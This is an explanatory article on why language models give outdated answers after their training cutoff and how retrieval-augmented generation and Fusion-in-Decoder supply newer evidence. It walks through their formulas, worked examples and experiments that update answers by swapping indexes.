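# Retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy for outdated answers, and how to decide when retrieval is needed

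## Why a language model's answers go out of date

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of text that its developers collected up to some date, and its answers to factual questions reflect the world as that text describes it. Some of those answers become outdated because the model stays the same as the world changes. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which the system looks up documents that may be newer than the model and adds them to the model's input before it answers.

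The index is the searchable store of documents. The retriever selects a few of these documents for each question, and a language model called the reader writes the answer from the question and those documents. Searching takes time and money and can turn up bad pages, so the system also needs a way to decide which questions need a search. That decision depends largely on recency demand, which is how recent the evidence must be for the answer to be reliable. For example, a ten-year-old document is recent enough for the boiling point of water, but not for a share price.

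### From training to an outdated answer

Training adjusts a language model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the collected text well. If thousands of pages name a certain person as a country's finance minister, the model becomes likely to complete a sentence about the finance minister with that name. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights without reading any document, and answering from it alone is called closed-book answering. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing.

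Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists a training cutoff of June 2026 for the model and a release date of 1 September 2026. Suppose that a finance minister in office since 2023 resigns on 20 July 2026. No page in the training data mentions the resignation. When a user asks in mid-September who holds the post, the weights still make the old name more likely, and a closed-book answer will contain it. That answer has been wrong for eight weeks, but it reads as fluently as a correct one.

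Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the standing instructions that precede conversations in the company's own apps. For questions about current officeholders, Anthropic instructs the model to give its latest information from before the cutoff, note that it may be outdated and point to web search. If someone new has taken office since the cutoff, the user gets a warning but not the successor's name.

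Whether a model warns that its answer may be out of date also depends on whether the question looks time-sensitive, and many questions do not. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers required intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US thresholds and did not indicate that its information might be out of date, although the European Union had made 15 µg/dL its biological limit in February 2024.

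### Changed since, never learned, or learned in several versions

The July resignation shows the simplest cause of a wrong answer, which is that the fact changed after the cutoff. Rewording the question won't help, because the weights contain nothing about the new minister. To test models past their cutoffs, Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, and had another model score each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference. Grok-4, from xAI, averaged about 1.7 on events up to late 2024. Its scores then fell sharply, while its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. Refusing is better than giving a wrong answer. Past its own cutoff, Google's small Gemma 3 4B refused only 12.6% of the questions and averaged 0.14 out of 2.

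When a model gives a wrong answer about the period after its training cutoff, it may be repeating something that used to be true or making something up. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) labels the first error stale recall and the second confabulation, in 3,511 samples for each of six open models. Llama 2, which had the earliest cutoff of the six, produced the most of both.

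If the resignation had happened in May 2026, before the cutoff, the model might still give the wrong name because it never learned the right one. Only a few weeks of text would mention the successor, and coverage before a cutoff is patchy anyway. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues found similar unevenness in outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4, whose average score dropped from 1.25 to 0.93 at February 2023 and then to 0.05 at December 2024. The scores between those dates are hard to interpret because the model refused to answer nearly half of the questions from that period and may have learned more than its answers showed.

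Language models are more likely to miss the details of a change than its main facts. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) used this reform to test 67 models, including several of the strongest of 2026. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could all name the successor of each of the 29 provinces that were merged into one with a different name. When asked for the new ward in a question that mentioned the reform, they answered correctly 40%, 65% and 46% of the time, respectively. These figures are lower bounds because some replies were empty, but weaker models that knew most of the new provinces correctly named at most 4% of the renamed wards.

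A model can also learn the names of both the old and the new minister and recall the wrong one. Training text spans many years, and the old name may occur in more of it. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" to describe this problem. The study measured each model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts a text, on monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month with the lowest perplexity. For RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, that month was in mid-2019.

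Language models can give outdated answers because much of their training text is old. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Web crawls made in 2023 still pick up copies of articles from as far back as 2016, and deduplication software misses copies that differ by a few characters. A minister who left office in 2021 can therefore appear more often than their successor in a 2023 model's training data.

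*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) examined models' answers instead of their perplexity. Old answers score well on a question-answering benchmark if its reference answers are equally old, so the paper compared each model's replies with the correct answers for every year from 2000 to 2023. Each question had had at least five different correct answers in that period. Replies were scored by token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words: "Silva" scores two thirds against the reference "Maria Silva". It would score 0 by exact match, a common benchmark measure that requires the two answers to be identical apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. Llama 2's replies agreed best with the answers of 2019, although its cutoff was September 2022.

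The researchers then trained Llama 2 further on questions paired with their 2022 answers. Its score for 2022 rose by up to 62% in relative terms, even with no date in the prompt. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, so much of the newer knowledge must already have been in the weights.

Later work complicates the idea of a single effective cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the perplexity method to 13 models and found that it missed the real end of the training data by 2.7 years on average. A simpler test came within 0.85 years. It gives the model a fragment such as "In 2021 there" and checks whether a past-tense verb or a present or future one is more likely to follow. The perplexity gap need not be an error, however, because Cheng and colleagues were measuring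 which version of an article the weights fit best, and they had found old versions in the training data. The verb test can place the present in 2022 for a model whose weights still fit the 2019 text of an article.

For officeholders there is now a direct test. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, assembled 8,746 handovers of posts such as head of state, chief executive and head coach, and compared the probabilities that four small open models assigned to the old and new holders. They speak of a conflict when, for a plain question q and the same question with a date cue c,

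P(old | q) > P(new | q), but P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c).

A further check discards handovers for which the model cannot produce the new name even when given the date. The old holder outscored the new one in 53–54% of all handovers, but only 4–10% of the handovers that passed the check were conflicts. In models of this size, then, most of the preference for old names does not seem to come from the model having stored the new name but failing to give it. Putting "As of" and a date before the question elicited the newer holder in 61–81% of conflicts.

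Large current models also give outdated answers. Of the 67 models that Phan and Nguyen tested, at least 20 had learned of the Vietnamese reform, in that they gave the right new province for at least half of the old addresses when the question mentioned the reform. When asked only which province an old address is in, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding only a date to the question raised that to as much as 100%. Fable 5.1 usually gave the old province and then added that it had changed, while Opus 5.5 gave the new one alone about half the time.

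The wording of the question causes some of these outdated answers. An address in an abolished district can prompt a model to answer with the old province. When Phan and Nguyen used a ward's new name, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85–93% of answers, but DeepSeek's model still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

It also matters where the date appears. Most deployed assistants could receive today's date in their system prompt, as Fable 5.1 does, but with the date there and step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. With reasoning on and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never named only the old province.

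All these failures can produce the same wrong name, which makes it hard for a system to decide whether to search. Adding a date to the question may be enough if the weights hold the newer fact, but otherwise only a document will help. Hossain and colleagues tried to detect conflicts automatically from a model's internal activations and did little better than chance (0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing). The system can search without knowing which failure occurred, provided the index holds the newer fact.

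### How old the knowledge is when people use it

The gap between a model's cutoff and its release has shrunk. The two older rows below use dates that Pęzik and colleagues compiled. The other rows use dates from the developers' pages: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the Fable 5.1 and Gemini pages already mentioned, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The launch date on Amazon's cloud service comes from AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*.

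| Model | Stated cutoff | Released | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | 6 August 2024 | about 10 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | 22 May 2025 | about 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | about 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026; January 2025 in some domains | September 2026 | 5 to 6 months; over 19 in some domains |
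| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | about 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | about 2 months |

A model's knowledge may end before or after its stated cutoff. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI gives a cutoff ten months later than the point at which Pęzik and colleagues saw its knowledge drop off, and the model's own answer, when asked, was two years earlier than that point. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can also extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and treats the release date as the only firm limit.

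The gap also grows after release. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.1 available until at least September 2027, when its knowledge will be 14 months old. A newer model does not always have newer knowledge. Anthropic lists the same knowledge cutoff, June 2026, for Fable 5.1 and the later Fable 5.2.

If a post changes hands every four years, at times unrelated to model releases, the chance of a handover during a two-month gap after the cutoff is roughly 2/48, or 4%. For a ten-month gap it is about 21%, and for 14 months about 29%. So for facts that last years, a model with a recent cutoff avoids most of the errors caused by changes after the cutoff. A recent cutoff does almost nothing for exchange rates, which go out of date within the day, and it can't supply yesterday's resignation. It also doesn't fix the problem of old versions in the training data, as Llama 2's tendency to give answers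 from 2019 showed.

### Why developers do not just update the weights

Pęzik and colleagues give two reasons why major updates to language models are rare. Retraining a large model is too expensive to repeat whenever something changes. Continuing to train an existing model on new text is cheaper but risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the new material damages older knowledge or skills. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues note that someone edits Wikipedia about every two seconds. Even Anthropic's quick update from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 took 84 days, during which a figure that changes daily would change 84 times.

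Researchers can also edit a model's weights directly to replace one fact with another, but real changes rarely happen one at a time. Vietnam's reform changed the address of nearly every household in the country at once, whereas the usual tests of editing, as Phan and Nguyen point out, insert each change separately. An edit may also fail to carry over to closely related behaviour. Van Adrichem and colleagues edited the weights of eight models to shift the year implied by their verb tenses. The tenses moved to within six years of the target, but the year the models stated when asked directly hardly changed.

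## How RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder answer from documents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name retrieval-augmented generation and a model that combines a retriever and a reader in a single probability formula. Few systems still use that formula, but it shows exactly how an old document can outweigh a new one.

### Dense retrieval

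Search programs traditionally rank documents by the words they share with the question. BM25, the standard formula, gives rare words more weight than common ones. It does badly when the question and the document use different words. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings, where the passage with the answer uses the word "villain".

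Their retriever, DPR, turns every text into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and compares the vectors. It uses two copies of BERT, a Google model that represents text as numbers. One copy encodes questions and the other encodes passages, and training gives them different weights. The score of a passage z for a question x is the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

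s(x, z) = q(x) · d(z) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + q₇₆₈d₇₆₈.

Because questions and passages have separate encoders, the system can compute all the passage vectors in advance. When a question arrives, it runs the question encoder once and looks up the k passages with the highest scores. A network that processed the question and passage together could estimate relevance more precisely, but it would have to run on every passage for every question.

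Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018 into about 21 million passages of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each. Encoding them as vectors took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs), and building the search structure took another 8.5 hours, compared with half an hour for BM25's word index. The finished system handled 995 questions a second because its approximate search does not compare each question with every vector.

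The scores mean something only after training has brought questions close to the passages that answer them. Each training example has a question, one passage z⁺ that contains the answer and several passages z⁻ that do not. Training minimises

L = −log [ exp s(x, z⁺) / ( exp s(x, z⁺) + Σ exp s(x, z⁻) ) ],

which raises the score of the right passage relative to the wrong ones. Much depends on which wrong passages the retriever sees. With seven random ones per question, the top 20 results contained the answer for 64.3% of development questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google queries. The final method trains on 128 questions at a time and uses each question's right passage as a wrong one for the other 127. It also adds, for each question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer. This raised the figure to 78.0%. On the test questions DPR reached 78.4%, against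 59.1% for BM25.

The retrieval score does not explicitly account for a passage's date. The encoder receives a title and 100 words, so it can use the date only if those words contain a clue to it. The passages also came from a single copy of Wikipedia, so the retriever had little chance to learn to prefer the newer of two versions.

### RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token

Lewis and colleagues attached DPR to BART, a model with 400 million parameters (another name for weights). BART has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The scores of the k retrieved passages become probabilities that add up to one:

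p(z | x) = exp s(x, z) / Σ_z′ exp s(x, z′).

BART then reads the question joined to one passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The system does not know which passage is the right one, so Lewis and colleagues treat the passage as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity over which the model averages. They average in two ways. For an answer y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

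RAG-Sequence: p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) Π_i p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

RAG-Token: p(y | x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z | x) p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁).

RAG-Sequence assumes that a single passage accounts for the whole answer. It computes the probability of the complete answer under each passage, then averages those probabilities. RAG-Token assumes that each token may come from a different passage, so it averages the probabilities across passages at every token. The two methods give the same result when the answer is one token long.

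They can differ a lot on longer answers when passages disagree. Suppose the answer is a minister's name and the year the minister took office. An old passage supports "Silva, 2023" and a new one supports "Costa, 2026", each with a weight of 0.5. For each part of the answer, the reader assigns a probability of 0.9 to the version in its passage and 0.1 to the alternative.

| Answer | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
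|---|---|---|
| Silva, 2023 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Costa, 2026 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Silva, 2026 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Costa, 2023 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

RAG-Token makes the two false combinations as likely as the two consistent answers. The effect would be smaller in practice, because a real reader's prediction of the year also depends on the name it has already generated.

Mixing passages helps when an answer needs facts from more than one. Lewis and colleagues had the models write quiz clues, and in the clue about Hemingway, RAG-Token used one passage to begin the title *A Farewell to Arms* and another to begin *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, no passage mattered much more than the others, because BART could complete the titles from its own weights. On Natural Questions, RAG answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases in which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Parametric knowledge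 therefore still affects RAG's answers and could introduce an outdated name.

RAG-Token can write its answer one token at a time, like a standard language model, but RAG-Sequence has to collect complete candidate answers first. It generates candidates from each passage separately, scores every candidate under every passage and adds up the weighted scores. A faster version scores a candidate only under the passages that produced it and counts its score under the others as zero.

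Training requires only questions and their answers, without labels for the right passages. It minimises −log p(y | x), and for RAG-Sequence the effect on a passage's score follows from the formula:

∂ log p(y | x) / ∂ s(x, z) = p(z | x, y) − p(z | x).

The last term is the passage's weight before the answer was known. The term before it is the weight the passage should have had given the correct answer, and it is larger if the reader gives that answer a high probability when the passage is in its input. Training raises the scores of passages that helped. RAG-Sequence gave exactly the reference answer to 44.0% of development questions from Natural Questions with this training, 41.2% with the retriever frozen and 31.8% with BM25 as the retriever.

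Both versions of RAG search for every question. Lewis and colleagues tried adding an empty document to the retrieved ones, so that the model could give weight to it when the search found nothing useful. They tested three ways of scoring the empty document, saw no improvement and left it out. It would not have saved any searches, because the system would have added it only after searching.

### When the old passage wins

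Suppose the finance minister who resigned in July 2026 is called Silva and her successor is called Costa. When the user asks the question in September, the retriever returns a 2024 profile of Silva and a July 2026 news report that mentions both people. The scores and probabilities below are invented. Each name counts as one token, so RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token give the same result.

| Passage | Score s(x, z) | Weight p(z given x) | Reader's probability of "Silva" | Reader's probability of "Costa" |
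|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, 2024 | 80.4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| News report, July 2026 | 80.0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The model multiplies each probability by the passage's weight and adds:

p(Silva) = 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.64

p(Costa) = 0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.70 ≈ 0.29.

It answers "Silva", although it has retrieved the report of her resignation. Swapping the two weights would not be enough to change this, because Silva would still lead by 0.51 to 0.43. The profile names one person and the report names two, so the reader's probabilities are more lopsided after the profile. If w is the weight of the new report, Costa wins only when

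w × (0.70 − 0.25) > (1 − w) × (0.90 − 0.02),

which means that w must be above 0.66. For that, the report's score would have to be about 0.67 higher than the profile's, and at present it is 0.4 lower.

If a better reader gave Costa 0.95 and Silva 0.03 after reading the report, the weight needed would fall to 0.49, which is still above the report's actual weight of 0.40.

Repetition also favours the old answer. Suppose the retriever returns nine old passages with equal scores and one new one, and the reader always copies the name it finds. For the new answer to win, its passage must get more than half of the total weight, so its score must exceed the others by more than ln 9, or about 2.2. A majority of old passages is plausible because old facts have had longer to accumulate pages.

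Further training could shift the weights toward either document. The rule above raises the report's score if the training answer is "Costa", but raises the profile's score if the training answers were collected in 2024 and the answer is "Silva".

For questions whose answers have changed over time, *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) recommends that models prioritise recent sources, but RAG's formula has no term for recency. Its reader model also processes only one passage at a time, so it can't compare passages that contradict each other.

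### Fusion-in-Decoder

*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduces Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which lets the reader use all the passages together when it writes the answer. FiD uses T5, another encoder-decoder model. For each of 100 retrieved passages, the system joins the question, the article title and the passage text, and cuts the result off at 250 tokens. The encoder processes each of these texts separately, producing one vector per token, and the system then joins all the vectors into one long sequence. As the decoder writes each token of the answer, it attends to the whole sequence, meaning that it computes a weighted average of the vectors in which the most relevant count most.

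In the minister example, the profile and the report are both available when the decoder generates a name. If the report states that Costa replaced Silva on 20 July, that sentence can make the decoder less likely to repeat the profile's answer. Whether it does depends on the reader's training. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) studied models that can read up to a hundred passages, simulating cases in which passages suggested different answers. In their best-performing settings, the models relied mostly on the passages rather than their weights, but contradictions between sources barely affected the models' confidence.

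Encoding the texts separately reduces computation. The encoder's attention compares every token with every other token in the same text, so a text of n tokens requires n² comparisons. Encoding k such texts separately requires kn² comparisons, while encoding them as one joined text requires (kn)². For 100 texts of 250 tokens each, that is 6.25 million comparisons instead of 625 million.

The saving in total computation is smaller, because attention is only part of the encoder's work. de Jong, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2022), in *FiDO*, estimate the multiplications in one encoder layer as

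12Nd² + 2Nnd,

where N is the total number of tokens, n is the number encoded together and d is the length of each vector. With d = 768, as in the smaller FiD model, encoding all 25,000 tokens together would take about six times as much computation as encoding them in texts of 250. Doubling the number of passages would double FiD's encoding cost but nearly quadruple the cost of joint encoding.

FiD spends most of its answering time in the decoder, because the hardware has to read stored data for every passage from memory each time the decoder writes a token. De Jong and colleagues made answering seven times faster by removing most of these reads and making the rest smaller.

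Increasing the number of passages FiD read from 10 to 100 improved its accuracy by 3.5% on Natural Questions and by 6% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. This must be partly because a longer list is more likely to include the answer. In Karpukhin and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, the answer was in DPR's top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions and in its top 100 for 85.4%. But other readers gained less from longer lists. Izacard and Grave note that most extractive readers, which copy a phrase out of a passage, seem to peak at around 10 to 20 passages. RAG-Token peaked at 10, though RAG-Sequence kept improving.

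FiD also needed training to handle so many passages. When Izacard and Grave trained it with five passages per question and tested it with 100, it scored 37.8% on development questions from Natural Questions, compared with 46.5% after training with 100. Training the five-passage model for another 1,000 steps with 100 passages raised its score to 45.0%.

The test results below, in percent by exact match, are now mainly of historical interest.

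| System | Size of reader (parameters) | Passages read, Natural Questions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, closed-book | 11 billion | 0 | 36.6 | – |
| DPR with an extractive reader | 110 million | 50 | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| RAG-Token | 400 million | 15 | 44.1 | 55.2 |
| RAG-Sequence | 400 million | 50 | 44.5 | 56.8 |
| FiD, base | 220 million | 100 | 48.2 | 65.0 |
| FiD, large | 770 million | 100 | 51.4 | 67.6 |

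FiD's smaller version beat both RAG models with about half as many parameters in the reader, so its advantage did not come from size. Retrieval also made a large difference. Even with plain BM25, the larger FiD scored 44.1% on Natural Questions, well above a closed-book model with 14 times as many parameters. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reached 64.0% with an 11-billion-parameter FiD reader and a retriever trained along with it.

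These scores don't measure how well a system avoids outdated answers, because the reference answers are old and the RAG and FiD systems use a December 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia.

### Which parts need training

RAG can update answers cheaply because the documents are not part of what training changes.

| Part | In RAG (2020) | In FiD (2020) | What it takes to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Plain text | Plain text | Encode the new text; no training |
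| Passage encoder | Taken from DPR and frozen | Taken from DPR and frozen | Train a matching pair of encoders and re-encode every document |
| Question encoder | Trained together with the reader | Taken from DPR and frozen | Train it to match the stored vectors |
| Reader | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on questions and answers | Train another reader, or today use an off-the-shelf model |

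To add the July report to the index, an operator runs the existing passage encoder on it and stores the vectors. This takes about 12 milliseconds of GPU time per passage at the speed Karpukhin and colleagues measured. Lewis and colleagues tested this kind of update by swapping one Wikipedia index for another, without retraining anything, and asking about world leaders.

The passage encoder is harder to replace, because after any change to it, all the stored vectors no longer match what it would produce. Izacard and colleagues had to recompute the index at intervals while training theirs. For 37 million passages, doing this every 1,000 steps added about 30% to the computation. Lewis and colleagues avoided this by freezing the passage encoder and training only the question encoder and BART.

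Freezing the passage encoder seems to do little harm to accuracy when training examples are few. With 64 examples, Atlas scored 45.0% on Natural Questions when only the question encoder and the reader were trained, 44.3% when the passage encoder was trained too, and 36.8% when the whole retriever was frozen. With 1,024 examples, training the passage encoder too raised the score from 44.9% to 47.0%.

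A frozen encoder can itself become outdated. Its training data contains nothing about a person or ministry that first appeared later, so it may embed passages about them poorly. BM25 doesn't have this problem with new names because it only matches words, which is one reason to use both methods together.

### From fixed pipelines to search tools

According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey from November, the default is now to put the question and the passages into the model's prompt and leave the model unchanged. Most systems today don't average over passages or encode them separately. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) finds the workflow nearly the same as in early systems, except that the reader is now a decoder-only model, which handles the prompt and its own answer as one continuous text. Prompting doesn't require access to the model's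 weights, so it works with commercial models too.

A long prompt lets the model compare passages directly, but processing them together again takes more computation. Choosing passages more carefully is one way to limit this. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) suggests sending the model 6 to 12 passages of 300 to 500 tokens each. That is at most 6,000 tokens, compared with the 25,000 that FiD could process.

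The pipeline first stores each document, with its date, both as searchable words and as vectors. It rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries and retrieves candidates by both methods. A slower model then reads the question together with each of the top hundred or so candidates and reranks them. The system removes duplicates and favours recent sources before passing the final selection to the language model. The language model answers with citations and should abstain or ask for clarification if the evidence is too weak.

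In the minister example, removing duplicates reduces the advantage of nine old copies over one new report, and dates in the prompt let the model identify the newer passage. But the new report still has to be among the retrieved candidates, and the model has to use the dates.

Some more specialised methods reuse the 2020 ideas behind RAG and FiD. RePlug, which the November survey describes, combines a model's predictions from individual documents, much as RAG did. *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) runs the model on each document in parallel and uses the results to choose each token. Compared with putting everything in one long prompt, it produces its first token more than 180 times faster and often does as well or better. *REFRAG* (2025) is closer to FiD. A small encoder compresses the passages into vectors, which the system can compute in advance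 and then feed to a decoder-only model.

A fixed pipeline searches only once. *SoK* (2026) points out that if the first query brings back the wrong documents, the reader has to answer from irrelevant text. More elaborate pipelines reduce this risk by adding steps such as query rewriting. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) calls these pipelines "enhanced" RAG and contrasts them with agentic RAG, in which the model guides repeated searching and reading.

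In agentic RAG, the model can call a search tool by writing a query. The results go into its prompt, and it then either answers or writes another query. If asked about the finance minister, it might first find the 2024 profile and then, because of the profile's date, search for news from 2026. The second search could find the July report even if the first missed it, but each extra round takes more time and money.

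The change also affects who decides whether to retrieve. In the simplest pipelines, the developer decides in advance by having the system search for every question. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that control when, what and how they retrieve. Such an agent can answer a question about the boiling point of water without searching, but it can also wrongly skip the search when asked who the finance minister is.

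## Updating answers by replacing the documents

Adding a new report to an index takes milliseconds, but the user gets a current answer only if the system then stops giving the old one. Researchers have tested this by keeping a model's weights fixed, replacing its documents with a newer or older set, and asking about facts that changed in between. The main experiments, from 2020 to 2022, used models that are now obsolete. They are still useful because they isolate the effect of the documents, which tests of live web search rarely do.

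### Two copies of Wikipedia

Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership positions that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, then asked the same RAG model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index.

| Index | Model names the 2016 leader | Model names the 2018 leader |
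|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the index changed most of the answers. The model had learned to answer questions with the 2018 index, and it did about as well with the older documents in the 2016 index. The gap between 70% and 68% amounts to one or two of the 82 questions.

The update was incomplete, however. With the 2018 index, the model still named the former leader for about ten of the 82 posts and named neither leader for about 16 others. The test does not show whether the old names came from the retrieved passages or from BART's weights.

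Izacard and colleagues ran a larger test comparing Atlas, their 11-billion-parameter FiD model, with a closed-book T5 of the same size. They generated fill-in-the-blank questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept only those whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020. For "Theo Walcott plays for ___", the answer was Arsenal in 2017 and Everton in 2020. They trained each model on 248 of these questions, using the answers from either 2017 or 2020, and tested it on 806 others. The table gives Atlas's exact-match scores in percent.

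| Year of training answers | Year of index | Score on 2017 answers | Score on 2020 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7 | 1.5 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2 | 53.1 |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1 | 4.2 |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5 | 60.5 |

After training on 2017 answers, Atlas answered 57.7% of the 2017 questions correctly using a 2017 index, while T5, which has no index, answered 12.1%. When the 2017 index was replaced with a 2020 one, Atlas answered 53.1% of the 2020 questions correctly without further training. The reverse also worked. After training on 2020 answers, Atlas scored 50.1% on the 2017 questions when given the 2017 index. T5 scored only 3.6% on the 2020 questions even after training on 2020 answers, probably because its original training text was written before 2020.

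Atlas's accuracy still depended on the year of its training answers. With the 2020 index, it scored 60.5% on the 2020 questions after training on 2020 answers and 53.1% after training on 2017 answers, a loss of 7.4 points. The corresponding loss with the 2017 index was 7.6 points. Some of the additional errors were outdated answers. With the 2020 index, Atlas gave the 2017 answer to 10.2% of questions after training on 2017 answers, compared with 3.5% after training on 2020 answers. Training on 248 examples was enough to produce this difference.

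On Natural Questions, whose reference answers are old, Atlas's score fell from 64.0% to 59.6% when it used the December 2021 Wikipedia instead of the December 2018 one. One question asks when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham. The reference answer is 2018, but Ireland won there again in 2022, so a system that correctly answered 2022 from current documents would be marked wrong.

### When new documents were not enough

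World leaders and footballers' clubs are fairly simple facts. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, tested whether replacing the documents also works for the wider range of questions that people type into Google. Annotators picked out the questions in Natural Questions whose answers depend on when someone asks, such as how many seasons a television series has or who has made the most three-point shots in the NBA. They then recorded the current and previous answers with their dates.

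Zhang and Choi then compared 267 stable questions, whose answers had not changed since 2018, with 209 updated ones, whose answers had. Their retrieval system was DPR with an extractive reader, trained on the original Natural Questions answers. The closed-book model was BART. Scores are again exact-match percentages.

| System | Stable questions | Updated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book BART | 28.8 | 5.3 |
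| DPR, December 2018 Wikipedia | 27.3 | 7.2 |
| DPR, February 2021 Wikipedia | 26.6 | 11.5 |
| DPR, February 2021 Wikipedia, further training on newer answers | 28.1 | 17.2 |

Switching to the newer Wikipedia raised the number of correct answers to updated questions from 15 to 24 out of 209. Further training raised it to 36 but barely changed results on the stable questions, so the system had not simply become better at answering questions in general.

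Exact match understates accuracy in all these results. When Zhang and Choi answered a sample of time-dependent questions themselves, they scored only 57%, partly because exact match counts "July 5, 1945" and "5 July 1945" as different answers. But the stable questions were also scored by exact match, so it probably doesn't explain why the system scored 15 points lower on the updated ones.

The system also cannot have recalled the old answers from its weights, because its extractive reader only copies from passages. Either the retriever missed the right passage or the reader selected the wrong phrase. A 2021 copy of Wikipedia still contains many names and numbers from earlier years, and a reader trained on 2018 answers may have learned to score them higher.

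In *StreamingQA*, Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022) measured how much retraining adds once the documents are up to date. They collected 11 million English news articles from 2007 to 2020 and wrote or generated questions dated 2020. About half the questions concern articles from the preceding month. In one condition, the researchers only added the new articles to the index. In others, they also trained the reader further on each month's articles or retrained it on the whole collection.

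Adding the articles had by far the largest effect. On generated questions about recent news, FiD's F1 score was 34.1 when the index stopped one quarter before the questions and 56.5 when it included the missing quarter. The table shows how much more training on the 2020 articles added, also in F1 on recent news. The first closed-book figure is for a model that had seen no 2020 articles.

| Model and questions | No training on 2020 articles | Further training month by month | Full retraining |
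|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, generated questions | 18.2 | 22.9 | 23.9 |
| RAG, generated questions | 33.9 | 33.8 | 36.9 |
| FiD, generated questions | 56.2 | 57.8 | 57.0 |
| FiD, human-written questions | 38.0 | 41.4 | 39.7 |

Training added at most about three points to the systems with an index. Better retrieval would have helped much more. When the researchers gave FiD the correct passage directly, its score on the generated questions rose from 56.2 to 72.7. Updating the reader helped most with questions about frequently mentioned people and organisations. The retriever found the right passage less often for these, presumably because many articles mention the same names, and a reader already trained on the news could make up for some of the misses.

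### Why the results differ

One way to compare the experiments is to divide the score with new documents alone by the score with both new documents and newer training. This ratio is 88% for Atlas on the 2020 questions, 92–97% for FiD in StreamingQA and 67% for DPR in SituatedQA. The comparison is rough because Atlas and DPR trained on newer answers, while the StreamingQA readers trained on newer articles.

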